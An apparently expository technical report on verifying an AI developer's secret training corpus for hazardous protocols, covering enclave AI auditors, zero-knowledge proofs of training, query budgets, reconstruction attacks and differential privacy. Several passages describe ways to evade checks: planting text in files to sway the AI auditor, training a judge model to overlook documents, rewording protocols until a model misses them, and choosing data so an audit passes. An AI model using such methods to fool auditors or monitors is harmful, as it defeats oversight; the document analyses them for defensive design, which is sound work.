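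The researchers also tested whether a model could reliably do a simple logical task. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 coloured points and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It answered correctly only 35 percent of the time, though it wrote correct code for the same check more often. Newer models should do better, but B would still be wise to leave hashing and counting to ordinary code and use the model only to judge meaning.

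### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, turns this idea into a detailed protocol. Rowstron works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. The protocol uses three AI agents, which are programs that plan their own steps with the help of a language model. B runs the *verifier*, which breaks a broad question into small ones. The developer runs the *prover*, which hands over data on request. The *auditor* runs in an enclave between them. An audit goes as follows:

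1. The developer signs a ticket with the date, a random session number and two limits: how many questions B may ask (for example, 40) and how many requests for data the auditor may make per question (for example, 50).
2. The developer starts the auditor, and both sides check its attestation.
3. The developer hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the names and hashes. If a file that arrives later doesn't match the list, the auditor stops the audit.
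4. B's verifier sends a question. The auditor can list files, read a file or search the whole collection.
5. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks everything else, and B gets no explanation.
6. The developer countersigns the answer, and the auditor sends B a signed certificate. B's verifier then chooses its next question.
7. At the end, the auditor writes a full log of what it read and how it reasoned. It encrypts the log with the developer's key and gives both sides a copy, which only the developer can open.

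The auditor and the developer also keep a signed transcript. The first entry covers the file list and the ticket, and each later entry is a hash of the latest request, the reply and the previous entry. Changing a reply afterwards would alter that entry and every later one, so the signatures would no longer match.

The limit on questions stops B from extracting a secret piece by piece. Forty answers, each with four possible values, carry at most 80 bits in total.

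Restricting the answers to four words also removes a serious leak. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) let three small models answer questions about a private collection in ordinary sentences. Questions designed to extract protected details succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time. They reduced this to 3 percent or less by retraining the models and having a second model censor the answers.

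Rowstron's protocol protects the developer's data much better than it protects B's questions. The developer runs the search tool, so it sees every search term and every file the auditor opens, and the final log contains all of B's questions. If B asked about a procedure it knew only from a spy, the developer would learn that B knew about it. The developer also sees each answer before countersigning it and could stall if it doesn't like the result.

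The developer could also make the search tool leave out certain documents. Rowstron replies that the auditor can catch this if it later opens a file that an earlier search should have returned. That may work for a few thousand files, but in a corpus of 10 billion documents the auditor would almost never open one of the 1,000 hidden ones by chance, so the search of A's corpus has to run inside the enclave.

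### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The verifier had to settle five questions about each codebase: whether it implements the paper, whether it produced the paper's results, whether it is complete and tested, whether it is production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct. To settle them, the verifier asked the auditor 23 to 54 smaller questions per codebase. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

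The first two questions should nearly always get a "yes", since the code came from the papers' own authors. Of these 42 answers, 37 were "yes", and Rowstron checked the five "no" answers and thought they were right. One repository lacked the operating system changes that the paper's method needs. In another, the auditor could not find the scripts for the experiments, but it noted that the paper points to a different version of the code. The auditor had correctly judged the files it was given, but they may have been the wrong files, which is another instance of the binding problem.

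As a control, Rowstron gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase. It answered "no" all 42 times, so it had not simply been agreeing with whatever it was told. However, telling one piece of software from another is much easier than finding a deliberately disguised protocol.

The other three questions did not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29 percent) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20 percent, apparently by dividing the 18 by all 105 answers, and describes the changed answers as borderline. B should therefore ask about concrete facts, such as "Does this passage give a temperature and a duration for the heating step?", rather than "Is this passage dangerous?"

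Rowstron used Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, to check the auditor's answers and did not check every one by hand. Gemini CLI answered the same questions with full access to the code and disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, all on the last three questions. In one case, the auditor had accepted a project as complete although, according to Gemini CLI, its source files were empty shells. The check is weak because the assistant and the auditor both used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and probably make some of the same mistakes.

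The main tests also lacked the protection the design depends on. Rowstron's computer did not support enclaves, so the experiment emulated one. The auditor sent the files it read to Gemini on Google's servers. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise, and A would never allow it with its corpus. The design also allows a small open model to run entirely inside the enclave, but the evaluation focused on Gemini.

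Duddu and He used real enclaves, on an Intel processor and an H100 GPU, with models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Signing the records added less than 0.2 percent to the running time. The protected models were less impressive on questions about a collection of 1,000 passages, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67 out of 1 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones.

### Reading 10 billion documents

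A's corpus is nearly three million times the size of a typical codebase in Rowstron's test. With 40 questions and 50 requests per question, the auditor could open at most 2,000 documents. If it chose them at random, it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of opening at least one of the 1,000 forbidden ones.

The alternative is to have the model read the whole corpus, which would cost about 9 million dollars at May 2025 prices. *EpiLens* (2026), a paper on a system for classifying epidemiology papers, reports that one judgement takes about 3,500 tokens of input and 1,400 of output, most of it the model's reasoning. That much input would fit one of A's documents, at 1,500 tokens, and 2,000 tokens of instructions. *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.0 in May 2025 at 10 cents per million tokens of input and 40 cents per million of output. At those rates, each judgement would cost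 about a tenth of a cent.

A state could afford that, but the prices are for an ordinary cloud service. A and B need chips in enclaves that both have checked, so time matters more than money. Duddu and He's fastest model took 1.9 seconds per record. At that speed, 1,000 chips would need 220 days to process A's corpus, or about a month if each chip handled eight documents at once. Duddu and He consider their method prohibitive beyond 100,000 records.

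A cheaper program therefore has to choose what the model reads. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a model with half a billion weights labelled the documents in a collection of 24 trillion tokens by subject and type. It had learned from a model 64 times its size and ran 50 times faster than the larger one. In a test on web pages, the larger model's labels picked out 98 percent of the pages from known mathematics sites while keeping 0.5 percent of all pages, and the small model performed about as well. A similar filter would leave 50 million of A's documents for the model to read, though it may work less well on documents that hide their subject, which mathematics sites don't try to do.

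The rough costs of the options are as follows:

| What the model reads | Documents | Price | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 10 billion | $9.1 million | 220 days |
| What a subject filter keeps (0.5%) | 50 million | $46,000 | 26 hours |
| A random sample | 30 million | $27,000 | 16 hours |
| What a keyword search flags | 2.7 million | $2,500 | 1.4 hours |

The random sample covers documents that the keyword search did not flag. The last row uses the false-alarm rate of EleutherAI's search for RSV. Even at one document a minute around the clock, a person would need about five years to read those 2.7 million documents, so sorting them may be the most useful job for an AI auditor. They take up about 16 gigabytes and would fit in the enclave's memory. The developer would then not see which documents the model opened, which matters because that choice reveals the question.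 In Duddu and He's test, an observer who saw which records an ordinary search opened picked out a relevant one in 63 percent of guesses. When the program read every record in a fixed order, this fell to 5 percent.

Even a very accurate model can't give a reliable yes-or-no answer about a corpus of some 10 billion documents. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000, it will report about a million matches in a clean corpus and answer "yes". To give an honest developer a 95 percent chance of a "no", the model could wrongly flag at most one document in 200 billion.

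Several rounds of judging would reduce the number of false matches. If a model wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 2.7 million documents, 27,000 would remain. A second model with the same error rate would reduce these to 270, which inspectors could read in a day. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both would probably wrongly flag many of the same documents. Each round may also discard a real protocol. Cleared inspectors would still make the final decision on a match.

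An AI auditor may be better suited to the developer's training code than to the corpus, because the code is far smaller and closer to what Rowstron tested. B can't learn what a secret program does from attestation alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a way around this, in which a model in an enclave reads the code and reports only its assessment. B could ask whether A's code loads text from outside the committed corpus or decrypts files before training. B would still need evidence that the developer had trained its model with that code.

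### Whose model is the judge?

A company in A could train its model to overlook certain documents, and B's companies could do the reverse. Researchers have no reliable way to rule out such hidden behaviour by examining a model's weights. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model and found no backdoors. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both states trusted would be very useful for checking complex claims but would require favourable developments in AI technology.

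Both states could thoroughly test an open model, whose weights anyone can download. But as Shumailov and colleagues point out, an adversary can also practise on its own copy. A's developer could keep rewording a protocol until the model no longer recognised it. A secret model would be harder to practise on, but then one side would have to trust its maker. The states could instead approve ten open models and draw one by lot after the developer has committed to its corpus. The developer would then have to find wording that none of the ten recognised.

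Duddu and He took their monitoring model from a different company than the models it supervised, to avoid bias in the evaluation. A and B could also each supply a model as a judge and send a document to the inspectors if either model flagged it. A protocol that B's model recognised would then reach the inspectors even if A's model did not flag it. But B might supply a model that flags harmless but secret documents so that inspectors read them, so the agreement would have to cap the number of passages inspectors may open.

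Honest models from rival countries also disagree. *Essential-Web v1.0* compared labels from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with those of two American models on 2,017 random web documents. Agreement was 0.92 for a document's broad subject but only 0.60 for its technical correctness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is another reason to keep the questions concrete. The comparison is weak evidence of how models would behave if their makers wanted them to disagree.

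Finally, the developer could put text in its files to influence the auditor's answer. Rowstron concedes that the protocol can't prevent this but says it preserves the evidence. The file list fixes the contents before the audit begins, and the signed transcript covers everything the auditor reads, so a developer that cheats this way signs a record of it. Rowstron also used two formal verification tools to check that the protocol keeps such a record.

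This is a reasonable deterrent for a company that a court can order to open the log. No court can order A to do so, and only A's developer has the key. B would also have little reason to ask, because a successful attempt produces a clean answer. The auditor could instead encrypt the log with a key split among several holders, as with the encrypted copy of the corpus. The holders would open a few logs at random after each round of audits, whether or not B suspected anything.

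## Cryptographic proofs that need no custodian

In every arrangement so far, A and B have to trust a custodian, a chip or a language model. With a zero-knowledge proof, only the developer holds the corpus. It runs the audit itself and sends B a small file, which B checks on its own computer, relying only on the mathematics.

The developer writes the whole calculation as a grid of whole numbers with a rule for each row, such as "the third number is the product of the first two". Any wrong step breaks a rule. B can't check the rows directly without seeing the data, so the developer turns the columns into polynomials, commits to them, and then reveals their values at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if there are about 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false calculation has roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. The developer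 also mixes in random numbers so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the data.

### ZkAudit

Early proofs of training covered only simple models, such as the decision trees that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* mentions. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended them to modern neural networks and built a complete audit around them, called ZkAudit. It begins with a proof of training:

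1. The developer commits to every record in the dataset and publishes the commitments.
2. Public random numbers fix the order in which the model will see the records.
3. The developer trains the model and proves, batch by batch, that each change to the weights follows from the previous weights and the next records.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The auditor then sends a program that computes something about the data or the weights. The developer runs it and returns the result, with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and weights.

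If the proof of training covers every step from known starting weights, it would show B that the developer trained this model on the committed corpus (binding) and that no document outside the corpus influenced the weights (completeness). No search of A's files can show this. The developer could still have trained another model in secret.

The proofs handle only whole numbers, so Waiwitlikhit and colleagues had to rewrite the arithmetic of training in whole numbers. To prove a division *a*/*c*, for example, the developer supplies a quotient *b* and a remainder *r* that must satisfy *a* = *bc* + *r*, with *r* smaller than *c*. This method always rounds down, which hurts training because each update changes a weight only slightly. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead made three image models about 10 percentage points more accurate.

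Researchers tested ZkAudit on a small recommender system and on MobileNet v2, an image model with a few million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision. Checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. From such timings, they estimated that proving an entire training run on images would cost as little as $282 with almost no loss of accuracy.

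An audit proving that none of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a rights holder's picture cost $108. Checking whether the recommender had suppressed an item cost at most $10.59, while an audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456.

The photograph audit costs about 10 cents per record. At that price, checking A's 10 billion documents would cost about $1 billion, on top of the proof of training. The developer would have to run B's program and would therefore see B's hazard list. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulation of the data itself.

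### The price of proving everything

Proofs have become faster since then, but nobody has proved the full training of a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes VeriLoRA, which works with models of up to 13 billion weights. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step and covers only a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. The paper also quotes an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to about $50 trillion.

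Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model has memorised the text. In benchmarks of separate components, the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds to prove on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. The method tests only A's model, not its corpus, and B would have to show A the passages it was asking about.

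Sharma's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), comes closer to B's problem because both sides have secret data. A bank suspects that another company trained a model on stolen customer records, but it can't publish the records to prove it. The bank commits to its records before training begins. The company commits to its training data and proves each training step, and an auditor checks every training record against the bank's list without seeing either.

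The comparison adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record. For A's corpus, it would produce 200 terabytes of proofs and take 1,000 machines about half a day. But the comparison finds only exact copies. The proof of training covers only linear and logistic regression, and was tested with at most 23 input variables. It also assumes, without proof, that two separate commitments contain the same data.

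### Proving only the steps an auditor picks

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to record the whole run but prove only randomly chosen parts of it. Their design relies on three kinds of evidence:

- Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the corpus, the starting weights and a detailed description of one training step. The description stays private, so the design hides the model's architecture.
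- During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of selected intermediate results and add them to a chain of hashes.
- A tap owned by the auditor hashes the messages that pass between the computers. Without the tap, the developer could make up a consistent record of a run that never took place.

Once the developer can no longer change the record, the auditor picks a training step and some random entries in that step's tables of numbers. The developer repeats the step on its own chips, then proves that the chosen entries match the recorded roots and that the arithmetic behind them is correct. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries has at most a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that repeating the whole calculation inside the proof would take about 100,000 times as much work as checking results this way.

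The repeated step must give exactly the same numbers as the original. Normally the numbers would differ, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add. Forcing a fixed order accounts for most of the extra cost of training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. The estimate excludes a common way of splitting each layer across several chips, for which fixed-order communication currently loses 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth.

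These figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. They write that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean a proof about the chips' actual arithmetic, since they also cite proofs using simplified arithmetic for larger models. A fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation would force them to redesign the protocol.

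The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. It still depends on equipment that B can trust. Someone has to install and guard the tap in A's data centre, although the tap only needs to output hashes.

### What a sampled proof would tell B

The design also lets the developer make binding claims about its data before training, for example that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the corpus. To prove this, the developer runs the classifier on randomly chosen documents inside the proof, so B never sees the documents.

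Such a proof can show that the share of forbidden documents is small, but it can't rule out a few. By the sampling formula given earlier, if 30 million sampled documents are all clean, B can be 95 percent confident that A's corpus contains fewer than about 1,000 forbidden ones. If the corpus contained only ten, the sample would miss them all 97 percent of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula that would give B a much looser bound. Under it, the probability that the true share exceeds the share found in *n* documents by more than *ε* is at most e^(−2*nε*²). With a sample of 30 million clean documents and a 5 percent risk of error, *ε* is about 0.022 percent, so the corpus could still contain 2.2 million forbidden documents. Lowering that to 1,000 would take a sample 15,000 times the size of the corpus. A and B should therefore use the exact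 formula.

Proving the result of a large classifier is also slow. At the speed Liang and colleagues report for models with just over a billion weights, proving the result for one of A's documents would take about two and a half minutes. A thousand machines would need 52 days for 30 million documents and 47 years for the entire corpus. A smaller classifier would be faster, but an enclave could scan the whole corpus in days without a proof.

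If the classifier is public, the developer can also learn what will pass and could practise on it, as on an open AI auditor. B could instead publish only a hash of the classifier, wait for the developer to commit to the corpus, and then reveal the classifier. But this would work only once, because the developer would know the classifier by the next audit.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (September 2026), by Liu and Sharma, takes a similar approach, but its system already exists. Each entry in the system's append-only record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after an update, and of the text used for it. A random draw decides whether the software will repeat the update, and the draw happens only after these fingerprints are fixed.

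Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the software first projects them onto a much smaller set of numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that a change can leave this projection intact only if it affects many weights, so such a change is easier to find by checking a few weights at random.

The record also contains a hash of every run of *L* consecutive tokens, where *L* is fixed. Suppose *L* is three and the tokens are 5, 2, 7 and 4. In a simplified version, the first hash is 527 and the second is 274. The software computes the second hash from the first by dropping the 5, shifting the remaining digits left and adding the 4. The real version uses a larger base and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

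B could hash its forbidden passages in the same way and look for them in the record. A match would show that the developer had used the passage (an inclusion query). If there was no match, the exact passage would not be in the recorded text (an exclusion query), though a paraphrase might be.

Hashes defined in this way appear to reveal the text, although Liu and Sharma describe their system as preserving privacy. Two neighbouring hashes differ only through the token that leaves and the token that enters. The vocabulary in their tests has about 100,000 tokens, so there are only some 10 billion such pairs, which a computer can easily try. B needs the base and the prime to look up its own passages, so if it also had the hashes in order, it could probably reconstruct A's corpus. To prevent this, A would have to insist that the lookup take place inside an enclave.

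What the record can show depends on what the trainer discloses. If the training data and the weights are both open, the record can show which data the trainer used and that the trainer excluded particular texts, such as test questions. If only the weights are open, it can show that the test questions were excluded but can't confirm the full contents of the training data. Liu and Sharma don't claim either result for a model that outsiders can use only through an online interface, which is how A would probably offer its model. The verifier also needs the final weights to check them against the recorded fingerprint, so this check would have to happen in an enclave too.

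In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the software repeated 1 percent of the updates. It almost always detected swapped, added or removed text in any amount that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. It also detected every altered model when they searched for changes that would preserve the fingerprint. The speed tests used two GPUs, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384.

These tests spread the undeclared text evenly over the run, but A's developer could concentrate it. Suppose each update uses 15 million tokens, so that training on the corpus takes a million updates. The 1,000 forbidden documents contain 1.5 million tokens, and the developer could secretly replace the text of one update with ten copies of them all. If the software repeats a share *q* of the updates, it will catch text hidden in *u* updates with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*u*:

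| Updates with hidden text | 1% of updates repeated | 10% of updates repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically 100% |

The record would therefore work well against a developer that commits to a cleaned copy of its corpus. If the training data were in random order, the 1,000 forbidden documents would fall into about 1,000 different updates, so B would almost certainly catch the developer.

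Completeness remains the weak point. A hundred copies of the forbidden documents would fit into ten updates, and B would catch them only one time in ten, though the model would probably learn less from copies concentrated in so few updates. To catch a single altered update 95 percent of the time, the software would have to repeat 95 percent of the run, nearly doubling the computation. The random challenges of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the same weakness.

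Even so, this is the best evidence of binding available, and B could combine it with a search in an enclave. The enclave would check the corpus against the Merkle root from the training record. The developer would not have to prove the result of the search, and B's hazard list would stay hidden. B would still need a better safeguard for the record than the obfuscated software that Liu and Sharma rely on.

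### When a valid proof misleads

A developer can also follow every step of a proof correctly and still deceive the auditor, because it chooses the data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied proofs that a model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. If the developer knows the test questions beforehand, it can choose training data that make the model do well on those questions and badly on others. One of their models passed an audit with over 99 percent accuracy but was right less than 30 percent of the time on new examples of the same kind.

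The proof in that audit was valid. It established that the provider had trained the model correctly on the committed data and that the model had answered the test questions correctly, but it didn't cover how the provider had chosen the data. Common statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not reveal the manipulation. Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable.

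As a remedy, they propose that the provider first commit to its model. The auditor would then draw new test data, and the provider would prove the result. With 10,000 new examples, a pass would show that the model's true error rate is at most four percentage points above the permitted one, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The auditor can't reuse the examples, because the provider has now seen them. Liang and colleagues also put commitment before testing.

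In an audit of A's corpus, the developer would likewise commit to the data before it learned B's questions. It could then no longer adjust the corpus to those questions, but it would still have chosen every document. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their remedy doesn't carry over to proofs of training. They suggest that independent parties could sign the training records, and the provider would have to prove that each record came from one of them.

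This might work for patients' or bank customers' records. But most of the web pages in A's corpus would have no such signature, and a signature on a laboratory protocol would show who wrote it but not whether it was safe to train on.

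## What the questions and answers give away

Even when a proof is perfect, B learns the answer, and B may have chosen the question to learn something the agreement doesn't cover. B can ask the developer to prove that the corpus contains nothing from a certain publisher as easily as it can ask for a proof about hazardous protocols. A may also work out from B's questions what B already knows. *Leakage* is whatever either party learns from questions, answers or refusals beyond what the two sides agreed.

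### Counting bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one *bit* of information, enough to cut the number of possibilities in half. If B asks *K* questions with *M* possible answers each, there are at most *M*^*K* possible sequences of answers, so B can tell at most that many possibilities apart. In bits, the limit is *K* × log₂(*M*). The AI auditor in Rowstron's protocol gives one of four answers, so with a *query budget* of 40 questions, the answers disclose at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, however B words the questions.

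Suppose an engineer accidentally left a 256-bit encryption key in the corpus. B could ask whether the key's first bit is 1, then ask about the second, and so on. Even if B obtained 80 bits this way, 2¹⁷⁶ possible keys would remain, too many for any computer to try.

The same budget of 40 questions per session hardly protects a list of licence partners. B can name a publisher and ask whether the corpus contains text licensed from it, and so check 40 publishers in one session. If licences are rare, B can cover more publishers by asking about groups. To find three licensed publishers among 1,000, B asks whether the corpus contains text licensed from any of the first 500, then keeps halving whichever group contains a licensed publisher. This finds one of the three after about 10 questions and all three after about 30.

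A limit in bits therefore caps the amount of information B can learn, but not its value. A would probably rather reveal 80 bits of an encryption key than the single bit that shows whether its weapons laboratory contributed text.

The bits revealed also add up across sessions. Four sessions of 80 bits make 320, more than the whole key. Rowstron lets the developer limit the number of questions within a time window, but that only slows such an attack. A should insist on one budget for the whole life of the corpus. If several states have the right to audit it, they would have to share that budget, since they could pool their answers.

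How much the answers disclose depends as much on their form as on the number of questions. A count of documents in A's corpus can be anything from 0 to 10 billion, so it can disclose up to 33 bits, and 40 exact counts could disclose about 1,300 bits.

B also gains from *adaptive* questions, where each question depends on the previous answer. Suppose B wants to know what share of the corpus is computer code, and may ask only whether the share is above a certain figure. B starts with 50 percent, then tries 25 percent after a "no" or 75 percent after a "yes". Continuing this way, seven questions narrow the share to a range less than one percentage point wide. If B had to submit all seven figures in advance and spaced them evenly, the answers would narrow it only to a range 12.5 points wide. With 40 adaptive questions, B could measure five categories of A's data mix to within a point.

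A fixed list could match that precision by asking for the binary digits of the share, but A's reviewers would notice such odd questions. Before approving a fixed list, they can work out what every combination of answers would disclose. The drawback is that B can't follow up on a surprising answer. The two states could partly make up for this by writing follow-up questions into the search program, which would run them inside the enclave and release only the final answer.

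### Rebuilding secrets from totals

A might agree to answer questions only about groups, believing that totals are harmless. Take four publishers, P, Q, R and S. B asks how many publishers in each group of three have a licence, and gets these answers:

| Group | Licensed publishers |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 2 |
| P, Q, S | 1 |
| P, R, S | 2 |
| Q, R, S | 1 |

No single answer shows whether a particular publisher has a licence, but the four answers together show which publishers do. Each publisher appears in three of the four groups, so the answers add up to three times the number of licences. The sum is 6, so there are two licences. The group that leaves out P has only one of them, so P has the other. The same subtraction shows that R has a licence and that Q and S do not.

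The computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors in the answers don't prevent this. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument. In a version with 100 publishers, where each answer is wrong by up to five, B asks about every possible group and then looks for any list of licences that fits all the answers to within five.

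Suppose B's list wrongly leaves out more than ten licensed publishers. One of B's questions was about exactly those publishers. The true count was more than ten, so the answer was more than five, but the count from B's list would be zero. B would have rejected that list. For the same reason, B's list can't wrongly include more than ten publishers, so B gets at most 20 of the 100 wrong, whichever list it chooses.

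This version of the attack is impractical because it needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack, in which B asks about random groups and the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of publishers. It requires more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of secrets, so well below 10 in this example.

B doesn't have to name the publishers or documents. Cohen and colleagues note that attackers can rebuild records from questions about combinations of properties, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. B could ask how many documents are in Thai, date from 2019 and mention a reactor. A single table of document counts by category reveals little about any one document, but it does reveal the data mix to B.

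These attacks also work in practice. Some of the same researchers rebuilt private data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to change how it protected the 2020 census.

For A, the danger is greatest with short lists, such as its publishers or the laboratories that supplied text. Working out which documents are among the 10 billion would take billions of questions, more than any sensible budget allows. But B could work out the status of 100 publishers from a few hundred well-chosen counts, so A should not treat totals as safe just because they cover many documents.

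### Differential privacy hides the wrong secret

Research on these attacks led directly to *differential privacy*, the noise-adding method mentioned earlier. A program is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any two corpora that are identical except for one document, no set of possible results is more than e^ε times as likely on one corpus as on the other. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^ε the "risk multiplier". At ε = 0, the one document does not change how likely any result is. At ε = 1, it can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

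Suppose this one document is a forbidden protocol, and A and B accept a false alarm on a clean corpus 5 percent of the time. With ε = 1, the alarm can sound at most 2.72 × 5 = 13.6 percent of the time when the protocol is there, so B would miss it at least 86 percent of the time, even with a perfect search program. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the general rule that, in the basic form of differential privacy used here, the miss rate plus e^ε times the false-alarm rate is at least 1.

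B can detect forbidden documents more reliably when there are more of them. The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. At ε = 1, the noise exceeds a positive number *t* with probability ½e^(−*t*), which is 1 percent at *t* = 3.9. If B raises the alarm whenever the noisy count is above 3.9, a clean corpus triggers it 1 percent of the time, and a corpus with eight forbidden documents escapes about 1 percent of the time. B would almost certainly detect the 1,000 documents in the running example.

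However, the privacy parameters of successive answers add up. If 40 questions share a total of ε = 1, each gets only 0.025, and the noise is 40 times as large. B could then distinguish zero documents only from about 313 or more. That is a serious loss, because ten long documents could contain the most important protocols.

A gets almost no protection for its data mix in return for this loss. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain why using an American study that linked smoking to cancer and ended in 1972. A smoker born after that may pay more for insurance because of the study's findings, but the study can't have breached their privacy because it never had their data. Differential privacy limits how much an answer can reveal because a particular record is in the data, but it leaves general findings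 intact so that the data remain useful.

The share of code in A's corpus is a general finding of this kind. At ε = 1, the noise would typically change a count of 1.2 billion code documents by about one. To blur the share by ten percentage points, A would need noise of around a billion documents. With that much noise, B could detect forbidden documents at the same 1 percent error rates only if the corpus contained some 7.8 billion of them, more than three-quarters of the total.

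Bluemke and colleagues see great promise in differential privacy for work such as tracking the spread of COVID-19, where analysts need overall figures and have no reason to see any one patient's record. B, by contrast, wants to find the exceptional record and has no legitimate interest in the overall figures.

Kearns and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They wanted to let an agency search a social network for terrorists or infected people while protecting everyone else. Standard differential privacy gives everyone the same protection, so they designed an alternative that protects only the people who aren't targets. The agency can investigate only a limited number of people, so a program ranks candidates by their closeness to known targets and adds noise to the ranking. In tests on two large social networks, this found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

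For A's corpus, such a rule would protect the harmless documents but not the forbidden ones, which is much closer to what both states want. It would also release only confirmed targets, so B would learn little about the data mix. But Kearns and colleagues assume that the agency can already see the whole network and reliably confirm who is a target. Here a custodian or an enclave would have to do the agency's job, and a harmless document that it wrongly confirmed as forbidden would lose its protection.

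Noise is easier to offset when B works from a random sample and can enlarge it. *The Test of Tests* (2023) shows how to make any statistical test differentially private by running it on several separate batches of data. At ε = 1, the private test needs at most five times as much data as the original test to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, and six times as much for a 95 percent chance. A sixfold increase would take B's sample from 30 million documents to 180 million, or 1.8 percent of the corpus. At ε = 0.01, the factor rises from six to 52, and the sample would cover about 16 percent of the corpus.

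### Keeping the hazard list secret

The developer must not see B's list, which contains usable instructions and perhaps information gathered by spies. B could try to keep the list secret by hashing each passage and giving the developer only the hashes. The developer would then hash every piece of its corpus the same way and report the matches.

But the developer would then know which of its passages are on the list, and it could also test guesses. Suppose it suspects that B is looking for a line of the form "heat the mixture to 60 degrees for two hours" but doesn't know the numbers. A thousand temperatures and a thousand durations make a million versions, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second. Adding a secret key to the hash doesn't help if both sides need the key to make the comparison, because either can use it to test guesses.

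*Private set intersection* avoids this. It lets two parties find the entries that their lists have in common while hiding the rest. One method turns each passage into a number and relies on the fact that the order of two powers doesn't matter. For example, let a passage be the number 3, and let both sides keep only remainders after division by 23. The developer's secret power is 5, and B's is 4:

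1. The developer computes 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and sends 13 to B. B raises it to the fourth power and gets 18.
2. B computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the developer. The developer raises it to the fifth power, also gets 18, and sends that back.
3. B sees that the two results match, so both lists contain the passage.

The numbers used in practice are so large that nobody can work back from the result to the passage or the secret power. Neither side can test guesses alone, because it lacks the other's secret power. Since only B makes the final comparison, the developer learns only the length of B's list, which B can disguise by adding meaningless entries.

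A, the developer, has reason to be wary of this method because B learns whether each entry matches. A list of a million passages can therefore yield a million bits, far more than any reasonable query budget would allow. A can reduce this by shuffling B's entries before returning them, so that B learns only the number of matches. An enclave could reveal even less by making the comparison itself and releasing a single yes or no. Even then, A couldn't check what B had put on the list.

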